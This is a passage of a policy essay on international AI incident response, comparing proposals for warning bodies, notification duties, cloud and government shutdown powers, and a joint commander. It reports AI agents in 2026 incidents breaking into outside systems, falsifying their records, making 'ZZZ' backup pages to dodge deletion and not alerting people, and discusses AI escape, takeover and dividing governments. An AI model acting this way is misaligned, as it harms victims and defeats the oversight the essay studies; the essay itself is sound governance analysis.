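Belfield contrasts his plan with one by Robert Trager and colleagues, whose International AI Organisation would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, and leave governments to regulate their own companies. That may be the better model for incidents, because an outside body could easily check whether a country requires companies to report, passes the reports on and has someone on duty at all hours to receive a warning.

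### Bodies for emergencies

*International AI Institutions* describes a separate model for stabilization and emergency response. Such a body would look for weaknesses that could turn a small failure into a large one, give early warning, coordinate the response, and help governments avoid unintended military conflict. The review's examples include the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for dangers to the global financial system.

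The legal scholar Simon Chesterman would give some of these jobs to an agency that would collect information about uncontrolled AI systems and notify countries of emergencies early. Its forensic team would trace who was responsible for such systems. A board of governors would oversee the agency continuously, because the full membership would meet only once a year. The agency would therefore do joint assessment as well as warning, and rival governments would have to accept its analysts' findings about their own companies.

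Another proposal in the review, by a scholar named Gutierrez, has the clearest decision rule. Member states would decide by supermajority, while a permanent secretariat would run an information network. The organization could also issue alerts modelled on Interpol's red notices, which are requests to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person, with each country deciding how to respond. Because a false alert could ruin a company, developers could challenge alerts before an arbitration board, though an appeal should not delay the first warning. A supermajority vote is suitable for lasting measures but too slow for the first hours of an incident, so the secretariat would need the authority to send alerts by itself.

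The main criticism of this model is that countermeasures against a dangerous system already in use may come too late. That is a good reason to invest in prevention as well, but a weaker reason to do without a warning system, because incidents can last long enough for a warning to help. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and the Medicare breach went undiscovered for eight weeks.

### The global compact

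On 6 July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organization in Mumbai, launched a plan in Geneva for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The group's report, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), describes how countries could agree on minimum safeguards while keeping their own laws. According to ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, the plan covers four risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control.

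Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a compact with five parts. An accord would define unacceptable uses, and a protocol would set common standards for managing risks. Under an insurance facility, insurers would require developers to adopt safer practices before covering them. The most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both the developer and independent overseers before release. The fifth part, an International AI Incident Reporting Exchange, would collect near misses, safety failures, incidents, newly discovered vulnerabilities and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

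The exchange would need at least two levels of access to share everything on that list. Most countries could safely receive a notice that an agent has escaped its test environment, but vulnerabilities and attack methods would help criminals if they leaked. The sponsors' public summaries don't specify who could see which information.

A commentary on the plan, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), suggests a common definition of a critical incident. The definition would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and significant loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report such an incident.

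The definition is much wider than California's, and the Medicare breach would probably have met it. A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report in August what it told Australia in September, although Australia would have benefited only if the exchange had passed the report on. But 72 hours is still too long for an attack in progress, since the break-in at Hugging Face would have been over, or nearly over, by the time the first report was due.

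The compact's most useful idea for countries without frontier developers is what its designers call demand-side governance. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) explains that a country can influence AI through its markets, public purchasing, infrastructure and energy. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't promise to report intrusions directly to the victim's country within a day. This wouldn't require a treaty, and several governments could use the same contract clause.

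At the launch, the heads of several humanitarian and civil society organizations and representatives of African governments supported the recommendations. ICT4Peace's account lists no American or Chinese official among the supporters. The sponsors cite similar rules in many countries as evidence that governments are converging, but governments that require their companies to report accidents can still refuse to share those reports with each other.

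Stauffacher proposes a division of labour that could fit around the compact. He draws on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on stricter common standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the global system. A binding agreement on AI would likewise cover only extreme risks from the most powerful systems. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as testing and incident-report formats, and make their own rules on everything else.

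This keeps the treaty short, but Stauffacher doesn't say whether the binding part would require countries to report incidents. If it didn't, a country could comply with the treaty without disclosing an accident.

### A coalition against a common threat

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want an international agreement to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests that the wartime alliance is a better comparison for such plans than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people often use.

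Non-proliferation mostly tries to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, while MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing it. Comparing the agreement to a defensive coalition also helps explain why rivals might accept such a sacrifice. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together despite deep hostility, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Members of a coalition unite to defeat a threat and can plan for what comes afterwards. In MIRI's plan, the halt would allow time for safety research and end once the problems had been solved.

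MIRI concedes that the threat from AI may not look clear, external or even defeatable. The lack of clarity is the hardest problem to overcome. Churchill offered the Soviet Union his support after Germany had invaded it, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence would be a threat. The danger might also come from a member's own laboratory, and the member might hope to profit from it.

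Wartime allies can share an aim against a common enemy without sharing intelligence or a joint command. Britain and the United States worked together on breaking German codes but hid most of that work from the Soviet Union, and Chinese Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other again by January 1941.

MIRI's aim is also very different from incident response. Members would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit dangerous research, and track chips to detect violations, whereas an incident body would let development continue and step in when something went wrong. An incident body would still be needed during a halt, because people would keep using existing agents. But combining incident monitoring with treaty verification could discourage people from reporting accidents.

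### Plans that everyone can read in advance

AI companies' safety policies set out when a developer will add safeguards or delay a release, but they include little about how it will work with cloud companies, hospitals and governments if the safeguards fail. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Companies tend to prepare too little because preparation is expensive for a few of them while the benefits go to everyone.

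Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could pool money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even though everyone wanted to avoid the disaster.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and use exercises and real incidents to improve the scenarios.

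Suppose one scenario is an agent spreading through rented servers in three countries. The developer plans to watch the agent for six hours to learn how it works. The cloud company plans to suspend every affected customer within one hour, and a hospital plans to move its patient records to a backup with the same cloud company. Each plan is reasonable, but together they would destroy the developer's evidence and might leave the hospital without records. The registry would show these conflicts while there was still time to change the plans.

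Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Participants could also put up a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. He says the registry could fail if companies filed impressive plans that they couldn't carry out, officials mistook paperwork for readiness, or an industry or agency influenced the choice of scenarios. The registry would not detect incidents, so it would have to work alongside an incident channel.

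He thinks a global version is unrealistic for now and would start within one country, between two allies or in one industry. It is the easiest of these proposals to try because it would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

The table compares the three most developed designs. "Open" means that the designers' published accounts leave the point unsettled.

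| | International AI Agency | Global compact | Scenario Response Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Probably American allies | Any country | One country or a few, with their companies |
| Sensors | Company documents, chip monitoring, later inspections | Incident reports and test results | None |
| Data rules | Monitoring hides what a chip is computing | Open | Scenarios widely available, plans restricted |
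| Decision rule | Open | Open for incidents; two approvals for releasing the most dangerous scientific models | Panel chooses scenarios; each participant decides its own response |
| Powers | Members could refuse to sell advanced chips | Minimum safeguards; enforcement open | Rewards for good plans, lost bonds for failing to act |
| Funding | Open | Open, with a separate insurance facility | Open |

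### What other governments want

Governments outside the United States and China have differing positions. Some French officials and advisers have favoured strong institutions. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led France's 2025 AI summit, called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards and a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France also hosted talks in the summer of 2026 that covered incident sharing and included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

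The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models, so it could contribute reports from its AI Office. But it may be reluctant to join a body that relies mainly on American evidence. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) describes European scepticism about dependence on the United States as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship.

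South Korea has passed a law that uses computing power, capability and social impact to identify high-performance systems. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to turn safety research into workable rules without stifling innovation, and has discussed insurance as a way to improve companies' incentives. Brazil emphasizes rights and accountability. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has published a framework that increases scrutiny as models become more capable.

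India and many poorer countries care more about who gets access to frontier models. The UN's expert advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher argues that these countries won't accept a binding agreement on extreme risks unless it also gives them access to open models and computing power. He warns that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty included a similar promise of peaceful nuclear technology, which many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept.

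The forum for such a bargain would probably be the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) also favours a system centred on the UN. China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, so smaller countries may soon have to choose between forums or pay for staff to attend several.

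### A small group or a broad one

Every new member makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a shared secret in any year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with two members, 10% with ten and 85% with 190. Governments know this, so they will share fewer secrets with a larger group.

A small group of countries is likely to miss part of an incident whose developer, rented servers and victim are in three different countries. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of being in a member country, at least one would be in a member country in seven out of eight incidents, so the group would often know that something was wrong. But all three would be in member countries in only one out of eight, so the group would rarely have complete information.

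Real incidents may be more concentrated than that. The Australian portal and the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents entered were both in countries allied with the United States. Many attacks also stay within one country. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite European figures for the year to June 2024, when 322 of 11,079 recorded cyber incidents, about 3%, affected more than one EU member. An allied group could therefore handle a good share of the early cases.

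It would work poorly if the servers were elsewhere. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Those countries have no frontier developer, but they would need a warning if an AI agent took over the same servers or if somebody planned to switch them off.

The two approaches can work together if members receive different levels of detail. A small group of allies could share detailed logs and newly found vulnerabilities, while every country would receive short notices listing the time of an intrusion, the server names and other traces to look for. Hugging Face and OpenAI found their connection with roughly that much information. Countries outside the small group could search their own records and report matches without seeing the logs. Mengesha similarly recommends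 compatible procedures over identical ones, so that separate groups can connect later.

Countries in the outer group may resent sending reports if they get little in return, and the allies may put too much in the secret category. The rule that a victim's government must always hear of a confirmed intrusion should therefore cover both groups. Membership of the inner group would not ensure that a government is told. Australia belongs to Five Eyes but still learned about the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox.

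## Who could order a response, and over what?

To end the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, and OpenAI stopped its tests and secured the model's weights. The published accounts mention no government order for these steps. A government that learns of an AI incident usually has to ask a company to act, and a foreign government has no legal power over that company unless the company does business in its country.

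### Eight actions and their owners

The table shows who controls the main actions in a response. The speeds are rough estimates for organizations that have someone on duty.

| Action | Who can do it now | Legal basis | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run or an agent | The company that runs it | Its own control of the system. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing | Minutes for the company, much longer for the Commission |
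| Revoke credentials | The service that issued the password or key | Its terms of service | Minutes, once someone identifies the credential |
| Isolate a network | The network's owner | Ownership. The EU's NIS2 directive also lets regulators give essential services binding instructions | Minutes for the owner, hours or days for a regulator |
| Cut cloud access | The cloud company | Its contract with the customer, or a court order | Minutes to hours, or days if a court is involved |
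| Patch the targets | The software maker writes the fix and each user installs it | Mostly voluntary, though the US cybersecurity agency CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch | Days to weeks |
| Preserve evidence | Whoever holds the records | US investigators can require internet and cloud providers to keep records for 90 days. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask each other for similar help | Hours |
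| Warn victims | Anyone who finds their names in the evidence | Data-breach laws mainly bind the organization that lost the data, not the developer whose agent took it | Hours, if the sender knows whom to call |
| Restore service | The victim and its suppliers | The victim's duties to its patients or customers | Hours to weeks |

Switching off a rented machine can erase its memory, so the cloud company should copy the memory first if it has time. Patching is the slowest step because the company that writes a fix can't make a hospital install it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a partial remedy to Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. His department's Project Gold Eagle collects lessons about resilience and lets federal agencies share cybersecurity information.

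Cloud companies can cut off an agent even when its developer doesn't respond, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws on frontier AI place duties only on developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered cloud companies too, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A cloud company that suspends a customer today relies on its contract, and may hesitate if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

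NORAD's commander directs aircraft that the US and Canadian governments own. The main difference for a joint commander for AI incidents is that some of the systems involved would belong to companies. That commander could direct government networks and response teams, and perhaps models in government laboratories, but could not stop a company's agent or suspend a cloud account unless the company had agreed in advance to obey or the law of its home country required it to. Even then, the company's engineers would have to carry out the order.

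### The order to cut off Fable 5

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline, in a way that no joint body should copy. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

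Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it do hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The episode does show that a government can get a model shut down within hours if it has a legal threat that the company takes seriously, and that an order aimed at one group can cut off everyone. Mondaq's *License To Model* warns companies abroad that they could lose American AI tools their work depends on, and a hospital in an allied country might lose them too.

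Two proposals would replace this kind of improvisation with a written procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit, suspend or shut down a model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and would have to keep the technical means to do so. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stand in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

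The July break-in prompted the bill, but the bill's emergency powers might not have applied to it. Those powers mostly cover behaviour outside controlled tests, and the bill applies only to systems that earn at least $500 million a year, which excludes an unreleased research model.

California's government published similar recommendations on 16 November. The state currently has no power to shut down a model immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the proposal, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control, but they would have to use the least restrictive measure that works. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger.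 Developers would have to plan with their cloud companies how to stop training and disable agents, and independent experts would regularly test those plans. According to the report, models already running on outsiders' servers would be hard to disable.

It is still unclear which American agency should be in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended clearer responsibilities two years before the Fable 5 order. In its scenario of AI research running out of control, the government would halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judge the model, and that the Commerce Department enforce restrictions only if the centre issues a written finding. Until Congress settles this, a foreign duty officer who needs an American company to stop an AI agent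 can't be sure which office has the power to compel the company.

### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher offers a framework for deciding how drastic a response should be. He considers only losses of control that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. No response plan can help with the irreversible cases, so he wants to prevent them. He divides the rest by cause. In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately works against its operators. Accidental cases have no adversary, but may involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can supervise them.

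Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and reset easily. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Against an adversary, officials should instead escalate, authorizing stronger measures one at a time and keeping each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher then sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

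| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | Automatic off-switches, sealed test environments, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing power |
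| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Class 0 can include closing a whole data centre. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from there to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. A capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable machines. He describes this as a short period of high urgency, and an hour's delay could matter far more then than it would later.

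He would use a stronger class only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the response would do. This limit is sensible, though officials would also have to allow for the chance of a false alarm. The July break-in would probably have stayed in Class 0, since OpenAI could stop it without touching anyone else's infrastructure.

That incident is also hard to assign to either of the two kinds of cause. The agents organized themselves without anyone planning it, as in an accident, but some also falsified their records, as an adversary would. An official who chose a circuit-breaker might reset it too early. Gruetzemacher concedes that he hasn't explained how responders would tell the two kinds of cause apart. He also doesn't cover how to detect and confirm an incident, and he admits that the boundaries between classes are unclear.

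For an international body, the largest gap is in planning for coordination between countries. Gruetzemacher recognizes that no single country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed AI systems, but he doesn't say who would authorize measures in several countries or what would happen if one refused. The framework can help officials choose a measure, but they would still need an agreement on who gives the order.

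### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher puts much of his hope in preparation and describes two forms of it. One keeps containment possible however capable an AI system becomes. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorization from a system under human control. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so they don't require anyone to outthink the AI system.

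Preparation can also reduce the harm that containment does. A country with food reserves, spare medicines and backup power can withstand a shutdown more easily, so its leaders are more likely to order one when they need to. The same is true of a hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records, because it can disconnect without losing access to them.

He argues that both forms would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. This is speculative because it assumes the system plans ahead and weighs the risk of failure. The second form is useful even if the argument is wrong, because food reserves and offline records also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks. Shutdown controls carry more risk because a saboteur or a panicking official could use them too.

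### Shutting down networks or power

The measures at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale would hurt nearly everyone. He cites a RAND study by Vermeer that considers shutting down the global internet, using specially built AI systems to hunt a rogue one, and setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics. No government has published a plan to use these measures against AI.

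These measures would do enormous harm. A network outage lasting days could stop deliveries of food and medicine, and a long power cut would endanger people on life support. Gruetzemacher thinks Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people. A network shutdown would also cut off the engineers trying to fix the problem, while an AI hunter might need to be as unrestrained as its target. A worldwide shutdown might also be incomplete. Vermeer considers one particularly difficult to achieve, and copies of the system could survive on disconnected machines and restart later.

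Existing law offers little guidance. The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communications during a war or threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how far that power extends to the internet. Gruetzemacher wants authorization at the highest political level and extremely confident verification for such steps, and admits that reaching that confidence may take time. His table lists international shutdowns as automatic circuit-breakers, but he also writes that automatic triggers generally don't suit Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. Avoiding automatic triggers is safer, and no joint officer should have standing permission to take such measures.

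### China's four phases

China has added AI incidents to the emergency system it already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, from preventing emergencies to rebuilding after them. Local governments normally handle emergencies on their own territory, and the government above them takes responsibility when an event affects two areas, but there is no higher government for an incident that affects two countries.

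The national cybersecurity standards committee applied the four phases to generative AI in its voluntary guidelines. These ask companies to prepare before an emergency, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models in real time, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their own performance afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests more specific measures for each phase:

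- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities will trigger which safeguards, and open a direct line to the authorities.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test for those abilities regularly, and companies that rent out computing power look for AI systems copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** developers restrict access to a dangerous model, including by their own staff, and cloud companies suspend the hardware it needs.
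- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

Companies still control most of the measures available in the third phase. But the Chinese state can also put pressure on users, many of whom work for it. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code is public, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The restriction is a useful precedent for open models, because a government can tell its own offices to stop using a program even when no developer can switch it off.

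China's system is less tested than its orderly structure suggests. Current rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the OpenClaw problem developed slowly enough for regulators to deliberate. No public evidence shows how quickly a Chinese official could stop an AI agent that was breaking into a foreign hospital's computers at night.

### What the 2026 incidents showed about coordination

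Simon, who studied disaster communication before turning to AI agents, thinks the organizations responsible for the 2026 incidents failed to coordinate. OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for how companies should disclose such behaviour, and has published its own proposal. Simon points out that one company's rules don't bind the others an incident affects. The most detailed records remain sealed at OpenAI, which has deactivated and encrypted the main model.

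The German programming wiki shows how little a victim can do alone. When its moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ" so that these would be deleted last. Only OpenAI could stop the agents. Responders also can't count on agents to report an incident. In the Hugging Face incident, only a handful of agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

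Simon proposes that laboratories, cloud companies and regulators write a procedure together before the next incident. It would define what they must report, require them to preserve evidence and set terms for independent access to that evidence. He also argues that a large cyberattack on a state needs a designated coordinating authority, as a natural disaster does, and would use the same structure for AI incidents.

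Israeli and Jordanian responders once rehearsed for an earthquake together and developed a joint procedure for using social media. In a controlled cross-border exercise, the team that used social media found 95% of the simulated casualties, against 86% for the team that used only conventional methods. This is encouraging evidence that responders from different countries can follow one procedure, but rescuers share the goal of finding casualties. In an AI incident, a company may want to protect its reputation or a government may want to keep a secret, so an agreed procedure would help less without a duty to follow it.

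His research on rumours suggests that companies would also need a way to check who had sent an order. After the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, people found one unverified rumour more believable because it was worded like a statement from the military's spokesperson. A forged order to disconnect a hospital could do as much damage as an AI agent. Digital signatures can prove who sent a message, but not that the message is correct. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident signed their messages while sharing a mistaken belief about how their test would be scored.

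### Three ways to assign authority

Governments could leave every order to the country where the company or server is. They could create a joint centre that analyses the evidence and recommends what each country should do. Or they could give a joint commander pre-delegated authority over a short list of actions that are easy to reverse, such as these:

- pause an identified agent or test for up to four hours
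- suspend an identified account, password or key
- block traffic between identified machines
- require a company to keep specified records
- warn a victim

The commander could not delete a model, close a data centre, disconnect a hospital, cut power or install a patch on someone else's computers. An engineer can restart a paused agent in minutes, but deleted evidence or a patient's lost treatment time may be impossible to recover.

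The table uses the example of the hospital in country B again. At two in the morning, an agent from country A locks the hospital out of its patient records. The same agent is also inside a clinic's systems in country C. The times in the table are invented, and they assume that all three countries are members and that the company can be reached at night.

| Hours after 2 a.m. | Each state acts at home | Joint centre recommends | Joint commander acts |
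|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The hospital disconnects its network | The hospital disconnects its network and sends its alarm to the centre | The hospital disconnects its network and sends its alarm to the centre |
| 1 | B calls A's duty office | The centre matches the alarm with cloud records from A and spots the clinic in C | The centre makes the same match |
| 1.5 | A starts calling cloud companies | The centre warns C and advises A to stop the agent | The commander warns C and orders a four-hour pause |
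| 2 | A is still looking for the company | A's officials check the evidence and their legal powers | The company pauses the agent and saves its records |
| 4 | A cloud company identifies its customer | The company stops the agent at A's request | A's ministers review the order |
| 6 | The company stops the agent at A's request | A and B compare records | The pause ends unless A has extended it |
| 10 | A finds the clinic in the agent's records and warns C | C finishes checking the clinic | C finishes checking the clinic |

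The agent stops after six hours in the first arrangement, four in the second and two in the third. The clinic gets its warning eight and a half hours earlier under either joint arrangement, because that gain comes from pooling evidence rather than from the power to give orders. The commander saves two more hours in stopping the agent. A could save most of that time without a foreign commander by letting its own duty officer order the same short pause when the centre recommends it.

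None of the arrangements gets the hospital working again by morning, because its technicians still have to undo the agent's changes to the access settings and check that it has left nothing behind. The faster arrangements mostly protect other places the agent might enter next. If A were not a member, the centre and the commander could only call and ask, as B does in the first column.

### Sovereignty, liability, mistakes and abuse

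A country may object to a foreign officer giving orders to its companies. The usual reply is that the country would write the list of permitted actions itself, pass the law that makes the orders binding and keep the right to cancel any order. This protects the country's formal authority well enough, but it doesn't help if the AI agent belongs to the country's own intelligence service, because a pause could expose a secret operation. The country would probably exempt such systems, and the other country would then trust the arrangement less.

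Members would also have to agree, before opening a centre, on who pays when a pause harms a company's customers. A disagreement over liability helped to stop the joint missile-warning centre in Moscow. Members could shield companies that obey an order in good faith from liability, and share the cost of compensating customers after a mistake. The protection should also cover a company that pauses its own agent before any order arrives, because its lawyers might otherwise advise it to wait. It should not excuse any carelessness that let the agent escape.

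A mistaken shutdown could cause the harm the responders want to prevent. The suspended account might also run another hospital's software, and an attacker might forge evidence to trick the commander into cutting it off. Short time limits reduce the damage, but a four-hour shutdown is too long for an intensive-care ward. Cloud companies would therefore need to mark accounts that support emergency services, and the commander would have to leave decisions about those accounts to the national government. The commander should also look for evidence from a source the suspected agent couldn't have altered.

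Governments can abuse emergency powers too. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5. The secrecy of the process made it hard to dispel the suspicion that the order was a punishment, though these events don't prove that it was. For orders against widely used products, the Atlantic Council wants a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours and an automatic end after 30 days unless officials present new evidence. California's proposal would add an investigation after every shutdown. A joint body could go further and send each order to all its members at once, so that no government could use the system against a commercial rival without the others seeing the order. Courts would still be necessary, because the members might all want to silence the same company.

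## When would a joint monitoring body or command work for AI?

In the hospital example, all three countries belonged to the arrangement, the hospital noticed the intrusion quickly and the company answered its phone at night. Real incidents will often be less convenient. NORAD's record suggests that two countries can share warning and even command if the threat suits the arrangement. Seven conditions describe most of what made Soviet bombers suitable:

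1. The threat comes from outside the members.
2. It leaves signs that independent sensors can detect.
3. The members own those sensors or can compel access to them.
4. There is time to act on a warning.
5. The response does not burden one member far more than another.
6. A warning does not reveal a secret that someone could exploit.
7. False alarms are tolerable.

The bombers met these conditions fairly well, although the United States paid most of the costs. Frontier AI meets some of them for some kinds of incident.

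### How well AI fits the conditions

The four developers that have acknowledged intrusions by their models in 2026 are all American. A joint body that included the United States would have spent the year investigating American companies, and the United States would have held most of the evidence. An attack by criminals or terrorists is more like a bomber raid, because members rarely want it to succeed. Some governments, however, tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners.

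A very capable system might also try to divide the members. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a suggestion that such a system could send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. This is speculation about systems far beyond today's, but members could, with little effort, agree in advance to report any such offer.

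An agent that breaks into a computer usually leaves traces that someone other than its developer can find. Outsiders can see much less while a system is in training. According to Rendall and colleagues, experts disagree about whether people would notice that an AI system had dangerous goals before it could act on them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers train AI on the methods defenders use to detect malicious behaviour. It suggests studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on a computer with no network connection.

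Another approach is indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies have long used. They list the signs that would probably precede an attack and then watch for them. Kelly's institute has adapted the method to loss of control over AI, and Kelly and colleagues presented it in Shanghai and Beijing in April. Rivals could agree on such a list without exchanging any data, but some of it would be guesswork because there are so few incidents to learn from.

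Companies own most of the sensors a joint body would need, and governments have little power over companies abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights at a few heavily secured sites. That could work for an unreleased research model but not for one whose weights are public. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may also refuse any monitoring of their data centres. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members of the executive council would work out with these agencies what the treaty's technical body needs to see.

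The incidents of 2026 left enough time to act on a warning, but there may be far less time if a system copies itself quickly or someone steals its weights. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that if a monitoring system detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Defenders could still use that information to prepare, but nobody could get the copies back.

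The burden of responding could fall very unevenly across members. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint commander orders 100 pauses in a year, and each costs the paused company $1 million and saves victims $3 million. If 90 of the companies are American and the victims are spread evenly across ten members, the United States loses $90 million and saves $30 million. The other nine members together gain $260 million, so they could easily compensate the Americans, but they would have to agree to do so before the first order. Real victims may be less evenly spread. Hugging Face, for example, is an American company, which gives the US government a selfish reason to want agents stopped quickly.

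A first warning often doesn't need to include secrets, but investigators who want to know why an agent misbehaved need its logs, which contain a lot of information a rival would want.

False alarms are tolerable when an alarm only sends a message, but much less so when it triggers a shutdown. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a study of diseases that spread from animals to people, says that false rumours can quickly lead to social disruption and unwarranted sanctions in countries that lack the means to check them. A joint AI body would therefore need technical staff it could lend to a member accused of harbouring a dangerous AI agent.

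### Six functions and three cases

The table applies these conditions to three cases. In the first, an agent has escaped its operator's control and the operator wants it stopped. In the second, a criminal or terrorist group is using frontier AI to carry out attacks. In the third, a rival state is secretly building a very powerful system.

| Function | Runaway agent | Non-state attack | Rival's secret project |
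|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Useful, because the developer's country can identify and stop the agent | Useful, though neither government may know who is responsible | Weak, because a denial proves nothing |
| Notification duty | Works if concealment is risky and honesty is affordable | Works for victims and for developers that spot the misuse | Fails, because the state wants secrecy |
| Pooled monitoring | Matches the victim's records with the developer's | Strong, because one member's traces help the others search | Limited to what a state can't hide, such as a huge data centre, unless it admits inspectors |
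| Joint assessment | Can show that an accident was an accident | Useful, but members may disagree about whether a state helped the group | Difficult, because the suspect would have to supply the evidence |
| Coordinated response | Strong, because every member wants the agent stopped | Strong for police work, patches and suspending accounts | Possible only among the rival's opponents |
| Joint command | May save hours through short, reversible pauses | Adds little unless the attack spreads very quickly | None, because the rival won't obey |

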